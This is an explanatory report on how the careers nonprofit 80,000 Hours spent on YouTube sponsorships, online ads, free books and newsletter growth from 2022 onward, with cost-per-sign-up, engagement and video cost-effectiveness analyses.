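# 80,000 Hours' paid marketing: YouTube sponsorships, free books and newsletter growth

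## Why 80,000 Hours began paying for an audience

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives people free advice on using their careers to do good. Most of its current work concerns the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2022 it started paying for marketing on a large scale. It paid YouTube creators to mention it in their videos, bought advertisements on social media, and gave free books to people who joined its email newsletter. It spent $2.65m on this in the first year, when it had the equivalent of about 24 full-time staff and contractors.

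Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when they were about to graduate from Oxford and could find no careers advice that compared how much good different jobs do. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical career, assuming 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. 80,000 Hours now offers written guides on its website, a podcast of long interviews, documentary-style videos, a job board, one-on-one advising calls and the newsletter. All of it is free to users and funded by donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

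The organisation developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and then do it. It still considers itself part of the movement but aims at a wider public. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking about altruism impartially and on a large scale.

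For most of its history, 80,000 Hours covered a dozen or so problem areas. In early 2025, its staff announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that they would put their active effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that laws and norms around it were still open to influence. Old material on other subjects stayed online, and the job board still listed other jobs, with a higher bar for inclusion, but the organisation told readers not to expect new articles unrelated to AGI. The change was smaller than it sounds, because AI risk had topped its ranking of problems since 2016. It still affects how to read the marketing figures, because the campaigns of 2022 to 2024 drew people to a general service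 about high-impact careers, in which AI came first among many subjects.

### From an advertisement to a new career

The advertisements are meant to lead people to visit the website, leave an email address, and then read or listen for long enough to take the arguments seriously. Some of those readers apply for an advising call or a job, and a few end up in different work. 80,000 Hours calls this last result a plan change. In notes to its 2018 review, it counted one when a person said that they had shifted their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to have more impact as a result.

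Zac Kenton, one of the cases in those notes, was a doctoral student in theoretical physics in 2016 and planned an academic career. He came across EA in the 80,000 Hours career guide and decided to move towards AI safety, which covers research, policy and other work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. After his PhD he worked as a data scientist. In an advising session, staff also put him in touch with AI safety researchers and helped him plan what to publish. By the time of the review he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford.

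His path was fairly typical. People usually read the material for several years before they changed careers, and almost none of the most valuable changes on record had happened without personal contact, either with staff or with the wider EA community. Advertising could bring in many more readers, but it couldn't add advisers. By 80,000 Hours' later count, the team received 5,663 applications for advice in 2022 and held 1,423 calls. By 2024 applications had risen to 9,444, while calls had slipped to 1,317. The bigger audience gave advisers more applicants to choose from but did not increase the number of people they advised.

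80,000 Hours made newsletter sign-ups the working target of its marketing. Its head of marketing, Bella Forristal, explained the choice in an early 2023 post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Subscribers receive advice repeatedly by email, while a website visitor may read one page and leave. Subscribers had also spent about twice as much recorded time on the website as other people. And sign-ups are quick to count, whereas a career change comes on average about two years after someone first hears of 80,000 Hours.

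The comparison of reading time is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already like the site are the most likely to subscribe. It does not show that persuading strangers to subscribe by offering a free book makes them keen readers. The better argument was that a marketer can see within weeks which advertisements bring in subscribers, and drop the bad ones.

Even without the delay, plan changes would have been hard to use as a guide. In replies to questions about the 2021–22 review, the staff member who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours said that its most ambitious measure took hundreds of hours to put together and depended on judgement calls that varied between assessors, and even for the same assessor over time. Most of the data came from case studies in which staff questioned people directly, which encourages flattering answers.

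In 2017, 80,000 Hours' main funder, Open Philanthropy, was already willing to judge marketing by proxies. That year it gave 80,000 Hours $1,125,000 for general support, including $125,000 for a first year of marketing and about $375,000 for a second year if the first went well. It planned to ask afterwards whether the marketing money had raised "proxies for outcomes we care about" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its list of examples started with newsletter subscriptions and included plan changes as the ideal.

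An organisation that steers its marketing by sign-ups discovers mistakes about the quality of its audience late. 80,000 Hours' marketing spending rose in the second half of 2022. At the two-year average, the people it brought in would not have changed careers until the second half of 2024. By then, Open Philanthropy had made three marketing grants. 80,000 Hours did not finish the analysis that led it to cut its advertising until the second quarter of 2025.

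### One marketer, then a programme

Staff had some reason to think that reach mattered. 80,000 Hours believed it had produced more plan changes in 2017 than in either of the next two years, even though its budget had grown. In the public version of its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours (2021) gave as a leading hypothesis that its reach had grown dramatically from 2015 to 2017 and that the new audience had given it "a one-off boost from low-hanging fruit". If that is right, new audiences do produce plan changes, but the easiest gains come only once.

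In the same review, 80,000 Hours announced that an existing member of staff would take a new post, head of growth-marketing. This did not work out, and that person left the role. In mid-2021 the organisation decided to hire someone new to work on outreach full-time. The job advertisement, *Open position* (2021), justified the role by noting that about 90% of American college graduates had never come across EA and just 0.5% of students at top colleges seemed highly engaged in it. 80,000 Hours thought the right marketer might increase its readership up to fivefold. Its goals for the first three years included doubling the newsletter's size and finding effective ways to spend a six-figure budget, "or even seven-figure".

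Forristal took the job in mid-January 2022 and was the only marketer for most of that year. She began with small pilots. By May the newsletter was on course to grow at four times its previous yearly rate, so 80,000 Hours decided to put more people and money into marketing. The team got the seven-figure budget in its first year, rather than in its third as hoped. In August 80,000 Hours advertised for a second marketer, who might spend more than $5m over three years and help readership grow to between five and ten times its size. Two recruits joined, one at the end of November 2022 and the other in February 2023.

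Marketing also became a formal programme. It was part of the website team but raised its own money on its own cycle, because its spending was so different from the rest of the organisation's. Funders could therefore choose whether to pay for advertising without affecting the salaries of advisers and researchers.

### What it cost and who paid

80,000 Hours spent about $120,000 on marketing in 2021 and $2.65m in 2022, roughly 22 times as much. Books were the largest item in 2022, at $1.04m. Another $910,000 went on sponsorships, which are paid mentions by creators in their own videos, podcasts or newsletters, and $338,000 went on digital ads bought directly from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Google and YouTube. Forristal's post does not break down the remaining $360,000 or so, though some of it presumably went on advertising the podcast in listening apps, which she mentions without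 a price. Marketing made up about two-fifths of 80,000 Hours' total costs for 2022, which it estimated at $6.66m.

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants specifically for marketing:

| Award date | Amount | Area of giving |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $3,000,000 | Growing the EA community |
| April 2023 | $2,492,000 | Growing the EA community |
| October 2023 | $2,400,000 | Growing the community focused on global catastrophic risks |
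| February 2025 | $2,700,000 | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |

The dates come from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Its *80,000 Hours — Marketing* (2022) and *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2023)* (2023) place the grants under "growing and empowering the EA community". *80,000 Hours — Marketing (October 2023)* (2023) instead refers to a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. Good Ventures had stopped describing the grants as EA recruitment more than a year before 80,000 Hours announced its turn to AGI.

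According to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025), the February 2025 award followed "December 2023 support", which suggests a possible fifth grant. However, as of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its awards to 80,000 Hours included the four marketing grants above but no grant of any kind labelled December 2023. The phrase most likely refers to the October 2023 grant by a later date, perhaps that of payment, or is a mistake.

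The four grants total about $10.6m. 80,000 Hours paid for sponsorships, ads and books out of this income, so adding the grants to that spending would count the same dollars twice.

### The case for spending

Forristal gave several reasons for the expansion, and the main one was 80,000 Hours' record. More than 3,000 people had told the organisation that they had significantly changed their career plans because of its work. If its free services move some users into better careers, more users should mean more such moves. 80,000 Hours expressed this idea in a 2025 job advertisement, writing that whoever took the marketing job would be "a multiplier on the impact of 80,000 Hours as a whole".

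The multiplication works only if readers who arrive through advertising behave somewhat like those who arrived without it. The earlier evidence for that is thin. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people with fairly valuable plan changes, recorded in 2018, how they first found it. Eight said through the EA community and three said through online promotion, which may not have been paid advertising. Online promotion mattered more for the most valuable changes, but the sample was small. Open Philanthropy also had doubts in 2017. It thought the work was valuable overall, but it found some of the organisation's accounts of its impact "salesy", suspected that they understated the role of the rest of the EA community, and judged that many of the biggest successes had come from networking that was unlikely to scale.

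Forristal had one piece of evidence about advertising itself, a small experiment with social media ads that 80,000 Hours ran in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had first found the organisation through those ads said that their career plans had changed as a result, and at least one had moved into a career that staff were especially excited about. Advertising can therefore lead people to change their plans, but the survey question asked whether plans had changed "in any way", which is a low bar. Her post also gives neither the cost of the ads nor the number of people who saw them, so the cost per changed plan can't be calculated. She expected the new audience to be less inclined than the existing one to act on the advice. She wrote that the organisation's internal calculations allowed for this and still supported the spending, but she did not publish them.

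Growing the EA community was itself a reason to pay for an audience. 80,000 Hours had long been the biggest single source of people learning about EA, and it still is. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. The survey doesn't show what happens to a typical new reader, however, because people who looked at the website once and left don't fill it in. Community growth also became a weaker reason to buy advertisements in 2025, when 80,000 Hours turned to AGI and said it would focus less on building the EA community.

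Advertising also uses a lot of money with very little staff time. The 2022 accounts show one full-time marketer, alone until late November, overseeing $2.65m of spending, while the organisation's other work cost about $4m and occupied some two dozen people. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, commenting on the August 2022 job advertisement, gave this as a reason to apply: "one digital marketer can effectively deploy a lot of funding".

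That is attractive to a funder with more money than good ways to spend it, but it doesn't show that each dollar did as much good as it would have done elsewhere. Answering questions about the 2021–22 review, a member of staff at 80,000 Hours wrote that marketing seemed "significantly less cost effective per dollar, though not necessarily per FTE", that is, per full-time worker. The case for the programme was therefore strongest while staff were scarcer than money. Most of what 80,000 Hours offers also costs almost nothing to provide to one more person, so when a campaign attracts unsuitable readers, nearly all the money lost is the price of the campaign itself.

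## YouTube sponsorships and online advertisements

80,000 Hours spent its sponsorship money mainly on YouTubers. In a typical deal, the presenter interrupts the video to talk about 80,000 Hours, and viewers who want to know more can follow a link in the description.

### How a sponsorship works

Staff looked for channels whose audiences resembled the people they already served. In 2022, and again in March 2024, they asked EA Forum readers which YouTube channels, podcasts and newsletters they liked, on any subject from mathematics to musical comedy. If people who care about high-impact careers watch a creator, the rest of the creator's audience is probably a good fit too. This method is cheap and sensible, but channels popular with EA Forum readers also have more viewers who already know 80,000 Hours, which pays to reach them as well. Forristal wrote in *80,000 Hours has been putting much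 more resources into growing our audience* (2023) that staff gave some weight to an audience's demographic mix, but more to the number of new people it could bring in.

The creators they chose included Tom Scott, a British YouTuber known for short films about science and technology. His advertisement had appeared by 7 August 2022, when an EA Forum user posted a transcript. The advertisement lasted about a minute and came about 16 minutes into a video. The person who negotiated the deal, presumably Forristal, then the only marketer, joined the discussion to answer questions.

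She sent each creator a list of talking points and some earlier advertisements she liked, then reviewed the script, the filmed video or both. She used the review mostly to veto things, because rewording is expensive after filming. Otherwise she encouraged creators to use their own tone and judgement, which in her experience persuaded more viewers to act. She discussed several versions with Scott, especially of the closing appeal, and approved both the script and the final video.

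Scott told viewers he had never had a sponsor like this one, because it wasn't selling anything: "They're asking if you want to help change the world." He described 80,000 Hours as a nonprofit that helps people find a fulfilling career that also does good, drawing on ten years of research with Oxford academics. He went through its website, podcast, newsletter and job board, stressed that everything was free, and offered an in-depth career guide to anyone who followed the link.

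He did not mention AI or any other specific problem. That suited a general careers service, and the promise of a fulfilling job probably reached people who would have ignored a warning about technology. But AI risk was already at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems. An advertisement that leaves it out doesn't select for viewers who might want to work on it, so 80,000 Hours has to identify them later through its website and emails. Its sign-up page offers new subscribers a free paperback, a weekly idea for increasing their impact, a weekly list of jobs, and recommended reading and listening.

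A sponsor can count how many people arrive through a creator's link and how many of them subscribe. This method misses viewers who search for the site later instead of clicking the link, and it credits the creator with people who would have found the site anyway. 80,000 Hours tracks visitors with web analytics tools, which Forristal acknowledged have systematic errors that staff try to correct for. The organisation does not seem to have published its rules for crediting a sign-up to a creator.

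80,000 Hours counted sponsorships as its biggest single source of growth in 2022. Forristal reported that one especially large sponsorship brought in around 18,000 subscribers, about 11% of the year's 167,000 sign-ups, but she didn't name the creator or the price. If every sign-up in 2022 had come from a sponsorship, the $910,000 spent on sponsorships would average about $5.45 per sign-up. Many sign-ups came from elsewhere, so the true average cost was higher, unless the videos kept attracting large numbers of people in later years.

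By July 2024, 80,000 Hours had also sponsored YouTube channels including Veritasium (science and engineering), Kurzgesagt (animated explainers), Wendover Productions (transport and logistics), PBS Space Time (physics), GothamChess (chess) and Elizabeth Filips (studying and productivity). Outside YouTube, Cal Newport's podcast and James Clear's newsletter had featured the organisation. Most of these have large general audiences. The job advertisement 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026) describes the people the organisation most wants to reach as "niche and unusual", so sponsoring a general channel also means paying to reach viewers outside that group.

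It is less clear whether creators discuss AI in the newer advertisements. After its turn to AGI, 80,000 Hours reported that its marketers were experimenting with "AI-first" audiences. Sponsorships continued after the cut that followed its 2025 impact analysis. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the paid marketing team hired an outreach coordinator in late 2025. By May 2026 the coordinator, Ailbhe Treacy, was managing sponsorships, and 80,000 Hours still named Kurzgesagt and Veritasium as partners. None of this shows what the creators said. One weak lead is a link labelled "80,000 Hours" in the Audible notes to the 28 January 2026 episode of AI Explained, a show devoted to AI news. The notes don't indicate whether anyone paid for the link.

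### Digital ads

80,000 Hours writes its own digital ads and pays platforms to show them to chosen audiences. In 2022 it aimed most of its ads at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities, who it believed had benefited most from its advice, but it also ran some much broader campaigns.

The work consists largely of making many versions of an ad, testing them against each other and moving money to the ones that perform best. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours produced hundreds of individual ads and nearly 200 short videos. It needed to test widely because results varied so much. When an EA Forum reader asked for detailed performance data, Forristal replied that ads within the same channel could differ by up to "a couple orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold, so she doubted that her figures would help other organisations. This variation also makes the average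 cost per sign-up a poor guide to the effect of further spending.

Testing finds the ads that do best on whatever the marketer chooses to count. Suppose an offer of a free book brings in ten times as many subscribers as an ad about AI risk. A marketer who counts sign-ups will favor the book offer, even if the AI risk ad attracts people who are far more likely to change careers. 80,000 Hours experimented with other goals, such as visits to particular pages and podcast subscriptions. By 2026, it wanted its next marketer to check whether "platform-reported results hold up against actual downstream outcomes".

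Ads can also put people off. An advertiser can limit how often one platform shows someone an ad, but has less control over how often that person sees the name across several platforms. Forristal surveyed people about ads that 80,000 Hours had run at very high frequency. She put little trust in the answers, because the sample was small and biased, and people annoyed enough to leave rarely explain why. She also worried that a mediocre pitch might use up the goodwill of people who would have responded to a better one later.

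### Renting an audience and building one

Sponsorships and ads reach audiences that someone else has built, and few new people arrive once the payments stop. In mid-2024, after some videos by the marketing team had done well, 80,000 Hours decided to start its own video programme. Chana Messinger joined in February 2025 to run it. In July she launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel of documentary-style films about AI, presented by Aric Floyd. Unlike Tom Scott's viewers, people who choose to watch one of these films have already shown some interest in AI.

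The first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. The second, *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler. The costs and audience figures below come from Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The last two rows apply her team's discount to the cost per hour.

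| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9m | 2.7m |
| Watch hours | 1.4m | 419,000 |
| Reported cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost if a watch hour is worth 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost if a watch hour is worth 1/300 of a reading hour | $33 | $117 |

Staff time accounts for roughly two-thirds of the cost. The team spent about 450 hours on the first film, and Messinger assumed the same for the second. (Her totals imply $0.42 an hour for the second film rather than $0.39, which makes no difference to the argument.)

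The discount applied to video time matters far more. Messinger thought an hour of video was worth less than an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because YouTube viewers are less likely to be in the target audience and tend to pay less attention. But fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours another way. She considered it reasonable to value an hour of video at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour on the website. Even at a three-hundredth, she wrote, the cost was towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours accepts from its other programmes.

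She gave no figures for those programmes, but they can be roughly compared with the organisation as a whole. In 2024 it cost $10.38m to run and recorded about 579,000 engagement hours, its estimate of the time people spend reading, watching or listening to its material, or about $18 an hour. In the worst case, the first film costs nearly twice as much per hour and the second more than six times as much.

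This is slightly unfair to the films, since most of those engagement hours were podcast listening rather than reading. Dividing the same budget by website hours alone gives $66, which is too generous to the films because the budget also paid for the podcast, advising and job board. In the worst case, only the first film costs less than $66 an hour. 80,000 Hours may have programmes that cost more than $117 for an equivalent hour and are still worth running, but the public figures don't support the claim for both films. At a discount of 1/30, the films cost about $3 and $12 an hour, and both look cheap.

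A bigger uncertainty is whether the channel can keep producing hits. The team had expected the first film to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At 50,000 views and the same average watch time, each hour watched would have cost about $20 before any discount. The second film's success makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but two films are a small sample.

80,000 Hours promoted the channel's first film in its newsletter, which went to about 500,000 people, and it had built much of that list through paid marketing. Messinger counted the newsletter promotion among the reasons for the film's success. It can't have been the main reason, because the viewers YouTube found later clicked on the film at a higher rate than the early viewers did. But earlier spending on paid marketing did help launch the film, and the $160,000 figure doesn't include it.

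The first film also gained the channel about 197,000 subscribers, at roughly $0.81 each, compared with at least $5.45 for a sponsored newsletter sign-up. The two are not equivalent. Subscribing to a channel takes one click, and YouTube then decides whether to show the subscriber the next film. 80,000 Hours can email newsletter subscribers whenever it likes.

Messinger admitted that the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed anyone's behaviour, and that it was unsure what it wanted viewers to do next. What viewers should do next is also contentious. One critic on the EA Forum followed the links from AI in Context to the job board and found that three of the top five vacancies were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which are trying to build AGI. The critic objected that much safety work at such companies had helped them release products and make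 their systems more capable.

### An outside estimate

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels, podcasts and a TikTok account about AI safety, including AI in Context. They wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They did not assess 80,000 Hours' sponsorships, and they did not count career changes. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

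views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or resources. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average AI safety video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber in the field. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Abramovitch and Chen then divided the result by the cost in dollars. They counted unpaid work at its market rate and subtracted any revenue the channel earned from that cost.

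They found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. As a benchmark, they estimated that a creator who pays YouTube to promote an existing video gets a view of about 15 seconds for $0.03, or 8 minutes per dollar. That figure isn't adjusted for quality, so it is better compared with Messinger's unadjusted figures, which are about 525 minutes per dollar for her first film and 144 for her second. On this measure, the films got 18 to 65 times as much viewing time per dollar as paid promotion would have.

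Sponsorships are probably much closer to paid promotion. Drew Spartz, who runs one of the other channels in the comparison, guessed that a creator could charge $30,000 to $70,000 for a sponsorship in a video with a million views. At that price, a one-minute advertisement gets at most 14 to 33 viewer-minutes per dollar, and fewer if it comes 16 minutes in, when many viewers have left. A minute of a trusted presenter recommending something is presumably worth more than a minute of an ordinary ad, but it would have to be worth several times more to match the films.

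Several creators disputed the data. Michaël Trazzi found that Abramovitch and Chen had understated the watch time of his TikTok account about tenfold. With his own figures for watch time and cost, the account's score rose from 18 to 389. Miles calculated that they had underrated him by a factor of at least 12, because they had overstated his funding and left out his popular videos on another channel, Computerphile. Some of the disagreement was about method, because both men's costs included an allowance for unpaid work. But errors this large are enough to change the order of the ranking.

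The weights are even less certain. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high rating partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles first. He had met most of them at a co-working space and a regular social evening, and he conceded that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and people in AI safety. He also treated the hundredth minute of viewing as worth nearly as much as the first, reasoning that hardly anyone acts on a very short video. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought the first minute mattered far more. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's short TikTok clips came first.

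One reader compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Trazzi made a similar point by comparing two YouTube videos. Siliconversations, a small channel, devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives about AI, which led to more than 2,000 emails from fewer than 80,000 views. A far more elaborate film by a bigger channel, Rational Animations, promoted the same campaign to about 18 times as many viewers but, as far as Trazzi could learn, produced many fewer emails.

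## Free books and the growth of the newsletter

80,000 Hours mails its free books almost anywhere in the world. The books were its biggest marketing expense in 2022, and staff hoped people would read them as well as sign up for them.

### An email address for a book

80,000 Hours was giving away books before the marketing programme began. Kat Manalac's *80,000 Hours book giveaway*, an undated post on the product-listing site Product Hunt, publicised a week-long offer of the organisation's then-new careers book. By 2022 new subscribers could choose from three books. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about threats to humanity's survival, and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* is an introduction to EA. The third was 80,000 Hours' own career guide, by Todd, which accounted for more than half of the orders.

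Subscribers have to click a link in the welcome email to claim their book, according to 80,000 Hours' *Welcome to our newsletter*. In 2022, 167,000 people signed up and 80,000 Hours gave away 45,026 books, so at most 27% of new subscribers took one. The average cost was about $23 per book, but only about $6 per sign-up.

Free paperbacks also attract bargain hunters. A commenter on *Choice of 1 Free Book (from a Selection of 3)*, a listing on the Australian deals site OzBargain, said they had taken *Doing Good Better* in an earlier round, never read it, and unsubscribed after a few emails. Under its current terms, 80,000 Hours tries to refuse orders from "freebie" sites and can stop the offer at any time. It has previously paused the giveaway when orders far exceeded expectations, and it once left some orders unfulfilled.

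80,000 Hours now offers four books on the same basic terms. It has added MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, about the moral importance of the distant future, and the career guide now has the title of the edition that Penguin published in May 2026. Two months before publication, 80,000 Hours had said only that it planned to give out some free copies later, through the newsletter. *Find a fulfilling career that does good*, 80,000 Hours' earlier page for the career guide, offered a free ebook as an alternative, but new subscribers can no longer choose one. The contract with Penguin may be the reason, though 80,000 Hours says only that it might offer ebooks if enough people want them.

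### Whether people read the books

In early 2023, Forristal reported the first results of a survey of people who had received a book. Of those who answered, 89% said they had read at least some of it and 38% said they had read it all.

These figures are probably too high. People who enjoyed a free book are more likely to answer questions about it, and some will exaggerate how much they read. Forristal told readers to adjust for both biases but had not yet worked out by how much, and she didn't give the response rate. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a fifth of recipients replied and nobody else opened the book, only 18% of recipients read any of it and 8% finished it. The published figures don't rule this out.

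Forristal also estimated that people had spent at least tens of thousands of hours reading the books, and possibly more than 100,000. Visitors spent about 120,000 hours on the whole 80,000 Hours website in 2022. Her range is plausible. If a book takes six hours to read and 38% of the 2022 recipients finished theirs, they spent about 103,000 hours reading, not counting anyone who read only part. If 8% finished, the total is about 21,000. The giveaway would then have cost between $10 and $50 per hour of reading, compared with $14.90 per hour for the organisation as a whole in 2022, according to a reader's comment on 80,000 Hours' latest review.

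80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have published a full analysis of the survey. Its review covering 2023 to mid-2025 includes books in total engagement hours. But the website and podcast account for all but about 51,000 of the 446,000 hours in 2022, and the remainder also includes video and audio articles. Either staff abandoned the higher estimate or they left out much of the reading that came from the giveaway. The second seems more likely because, according to a footnote, the figures exclude "most engagement time coming from paid marketing".

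One EA Forum reader was surprised that the books cost more than the ads that brought people to the site, and asked why 80,000 Hours didn't send ebooks or drop the gift. Forristal replied that the book was more than an incentive. She thought most of the value probably came from people in the target audience reading it, and she might have been excited to give the books away even without any connection to 80,000 Hours.

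She preferred paper because people are more likely to read something that arrives in the post. She had seen older, smaller-scale data in which the vast majority of people who were offered a code for a free ebook never redeemed it, though she couldn't find the source again. The organisation could distribute its own book as an ebook for free, but Forristal thought an ebook of either of the other two titles would cost a quarter to a half as much as a paperback. For those titles, paper is better value if it makes someone two to four times as likely to read the book, which is quite believable.

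If Forristal is right about where the value lies, cost per sign-up is a poor way to judge the giveaway. Someone who reads *The Precipice* and later goes to work on pandemic prevention is a success even if they unsubscribe, while a subscriber who never reads the book may not be. This may be part of why the giveaway survived the 2025 cut to ads and sponsorships. But if cost per sign-up is a poor measure, the giveaway needs other evidence that it works. 80,000 Hours could offer books to a random half of new subscribers and check some years later whether more of them had changed careers than those who weren't offered one.

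### Three editions of the career guide

More than half of the people who ordered a book in the giveaway's first big year chose the career guide, which 80,000 Hours already considered out of date. The guide was the organisation's core content from 2016 to 2019, and the printed version dated from late 2016. Staff replaced it with a series of articles on "key ideas", which they expected to be more accurate in some ways and to appeal more to their target audience, and put notices on the guide's web pages saying that it was out of date.

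That may not have done much harm. In the discussion of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022, the website team's manager wrote that dropping the guide might have been a mistake, because users kept saying how much it had helped them get started. A reader suggested that the guide worked because it taught people how to compare options rather than telling them what to think about particular problems.

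The second edition came out in 2023. 80,000 Hours (2023) listed changes to its advice on career planning and career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that help someone do more good later). It also put more emphasis on avoiding harm, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder the organisation had held up as a good example.

Newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher in the month after the launch than in the month before. This is the clearest case of growth that 80,000 Hours got by improving its product instead of buying more advertising. It still paid for some of this growth, by offering a free printed copy of the new guide to anyone who subscribed and giving readers a link for sending free copies to friends. Weekly time spent on the website also rose by about 30% over the first six months, which is harder to attribute to the giveaway because a paperback gives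 people no particular reason to read more online.

For the third edition, Todd spent most of a year revising the text and added material on AI, including a chapter on its most pressing risks. The book remains a general introduction to choosing a career. 80,000 Hours says that its earlier self-published book reached about 60,000 readers and that Penguin hopes for around 200,000 within two years. Many of those 60,000 probably paid nothing, since the 2022 giveaway alone accounts for about 22,500 copies, based on the reported share of orders. People who buy the new edition in a shop pay for their own copy and don't have to leave an email address, so a bestseller could greatly increase the organisation's reach but add few recorded sign-ups.

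### What a new subscriber cost

The figures below come from 80,000 Hours, except for the last column, which divides the website's hours by the number of subscribers. That is a crude measure, since many visitors don't subscribe.

| Year | Subscribers at year end | Books given away | Website hours | Website minutes per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 179,337 | not reported | 108,737 | 36 |
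| 2021 | 170,725 | not reported | 86,822 | 31 |
| 2022 | 279,037 | 45,026 | 119,649 | 26 |
| 2023 | 428,532 | 45,459 | 153,164 | 21 |
| 2024 | 562,535 | 32,312 | 157,239 | 17 |

The newsletter list more than tripled in three years. In 2022 it gained 167,000 sign-ups but grew by only about 108,000, so about 59,000 people either left or had their addresses removed by 80,000 Hours.

In an early EA Forum post asking readers to tell friends about the giveaway, 80,000 Hours said its normal unsubscribe rate was under 15% a year. A commenter who knew the figures expected more departures than usual, from people who only wanted the book. If existing subscribers left at 15%, about 33,000 of the 59,000 unsubscribers were new, or a fifth of the year's recruits. That share may be too high, because the list had already lost about 22% of its starting size in 2021. If existing subscribers left at that rate,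 13% of the recruits were gone by the end of the year. Either figure is respectable for people attracted by a free book, though many had joined only a few months earlier.

Dividing the $2.65m marketing budget by all 167,000 sign-ups gives about $16 each. But 30,000 people had signed up in 2021, when 80,000 Hours spent only $120,000. The extra $2.53m coincided with an extra 137,000 sign-ups, or about $18 each. The cost was about $24 per subscriber when measured against the list's net growth.

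None of these figures is the cost of gaining one more subscriber. In late 2021 the organisation redesigned the prompts on its website to get more visitors to subscribe, so spending did not produce all of the increase. Some of the budget also went on promoting the podcast and advising. The average also combines the sponsorship that brought in 18,000 people with ads whose results varied widely.

According to the early post, about 1 in 300 subscribers had made a change of plans that 80,000 Hours counted as significant, and about 1 in 10,000 had made one that it thought might be among the most valuable. At $18 a sign-up, a significant change would cost about $5,400 and one of the potentially most valuable changes about $180,000, which looks like a bargain if the change lasts for decades.

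The estimate assumes, though, that the newsletter caused the changes and that new subscribers were as likely to change their plans as earlier ones. The first assumption is doubtful because the commenter admitted that the link was only a correlation. The second is probably false, since Forristal reported that the new audience was significantly less inclined towards the advice on almost every measure. If new subscribers were a tenth as likely to change plans, each significant change would cost $54,000. However, the historical rate counts only people who had already changed plans, so it understates how many eventually will.

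In the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours scaled back the marketing aimed at sign-ups. The list grew more slowly as a result, and website visits fell. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours claimed "over 500,000" subscribers. That is lower than the count for the end of 2024, but it doesn't show that the list shrank, because 80,000 Hours also uses this stock phrase on its sign-up page and in its Substack announcement.

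### More subscribers, little more reading

Time spent on the website rose by 38% in 2022 and 28% in 2023. In 2024 it rose by only about 3%, although the mailing list grew by 31%.

An EA Forum reader commenting on 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022 pointed out that people spent only 10% more time on the site in 2022 than in 2020, despite the far bigger marketing budget. The reader suggested that subscribers might be reading the emails instead of the website, or might need time to warm to the ideas.

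Forristal thought timing explained a lot. She had spent the first half of 2022 on small pilots, and reading time in the second half was 50% higher than in the second half of 2020. Also, 2020 was an unusually good year because people were stuck at home and the site had articles on COVID-19 before many others did. She agreed that new subscribers often take a while to become keen readers, but doubted that the emails replaced much reading on the site.

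Her other reasons were that she had aimed at reaching new people, had made almost no effort to get existing users to read more, and had reached people who were less interested in the advice. Old articles also lose readers as they go out of date and fall in search rankings, so the site has to keep gaining readers to maintain its audience. The manager of the website team added that it had published little in 2021, after losing several senior people, and that it had lost readers by neglecting the career guide. She said that reading time due to marketing had in fact grown many times over, from a very low base.

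If the main problem in 2022 was that the new subscribers had only just arrived, reading time should have kept rising as they settled in. It did rise in 2023, helped by the new career guide late in the year. But it hardly moved in 2024, although the people recruited in 2022 had by then been on the list for well over a year and another 150,000 subscribers had joined on net. A delay before new subscribers start reading can't explain much of the lack of growth in 2024.

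Forristal had good evidence that the newsletter gets people to read, because whenever it linked to a page, she saw a spike in the time people spent there. But it doesn't take many readers to cause a spike. The early post reported that 20% to 35% of subscribers opened a typical email, and Forristal counted clicks in the thousands, from a list of more than a quarter of a million.

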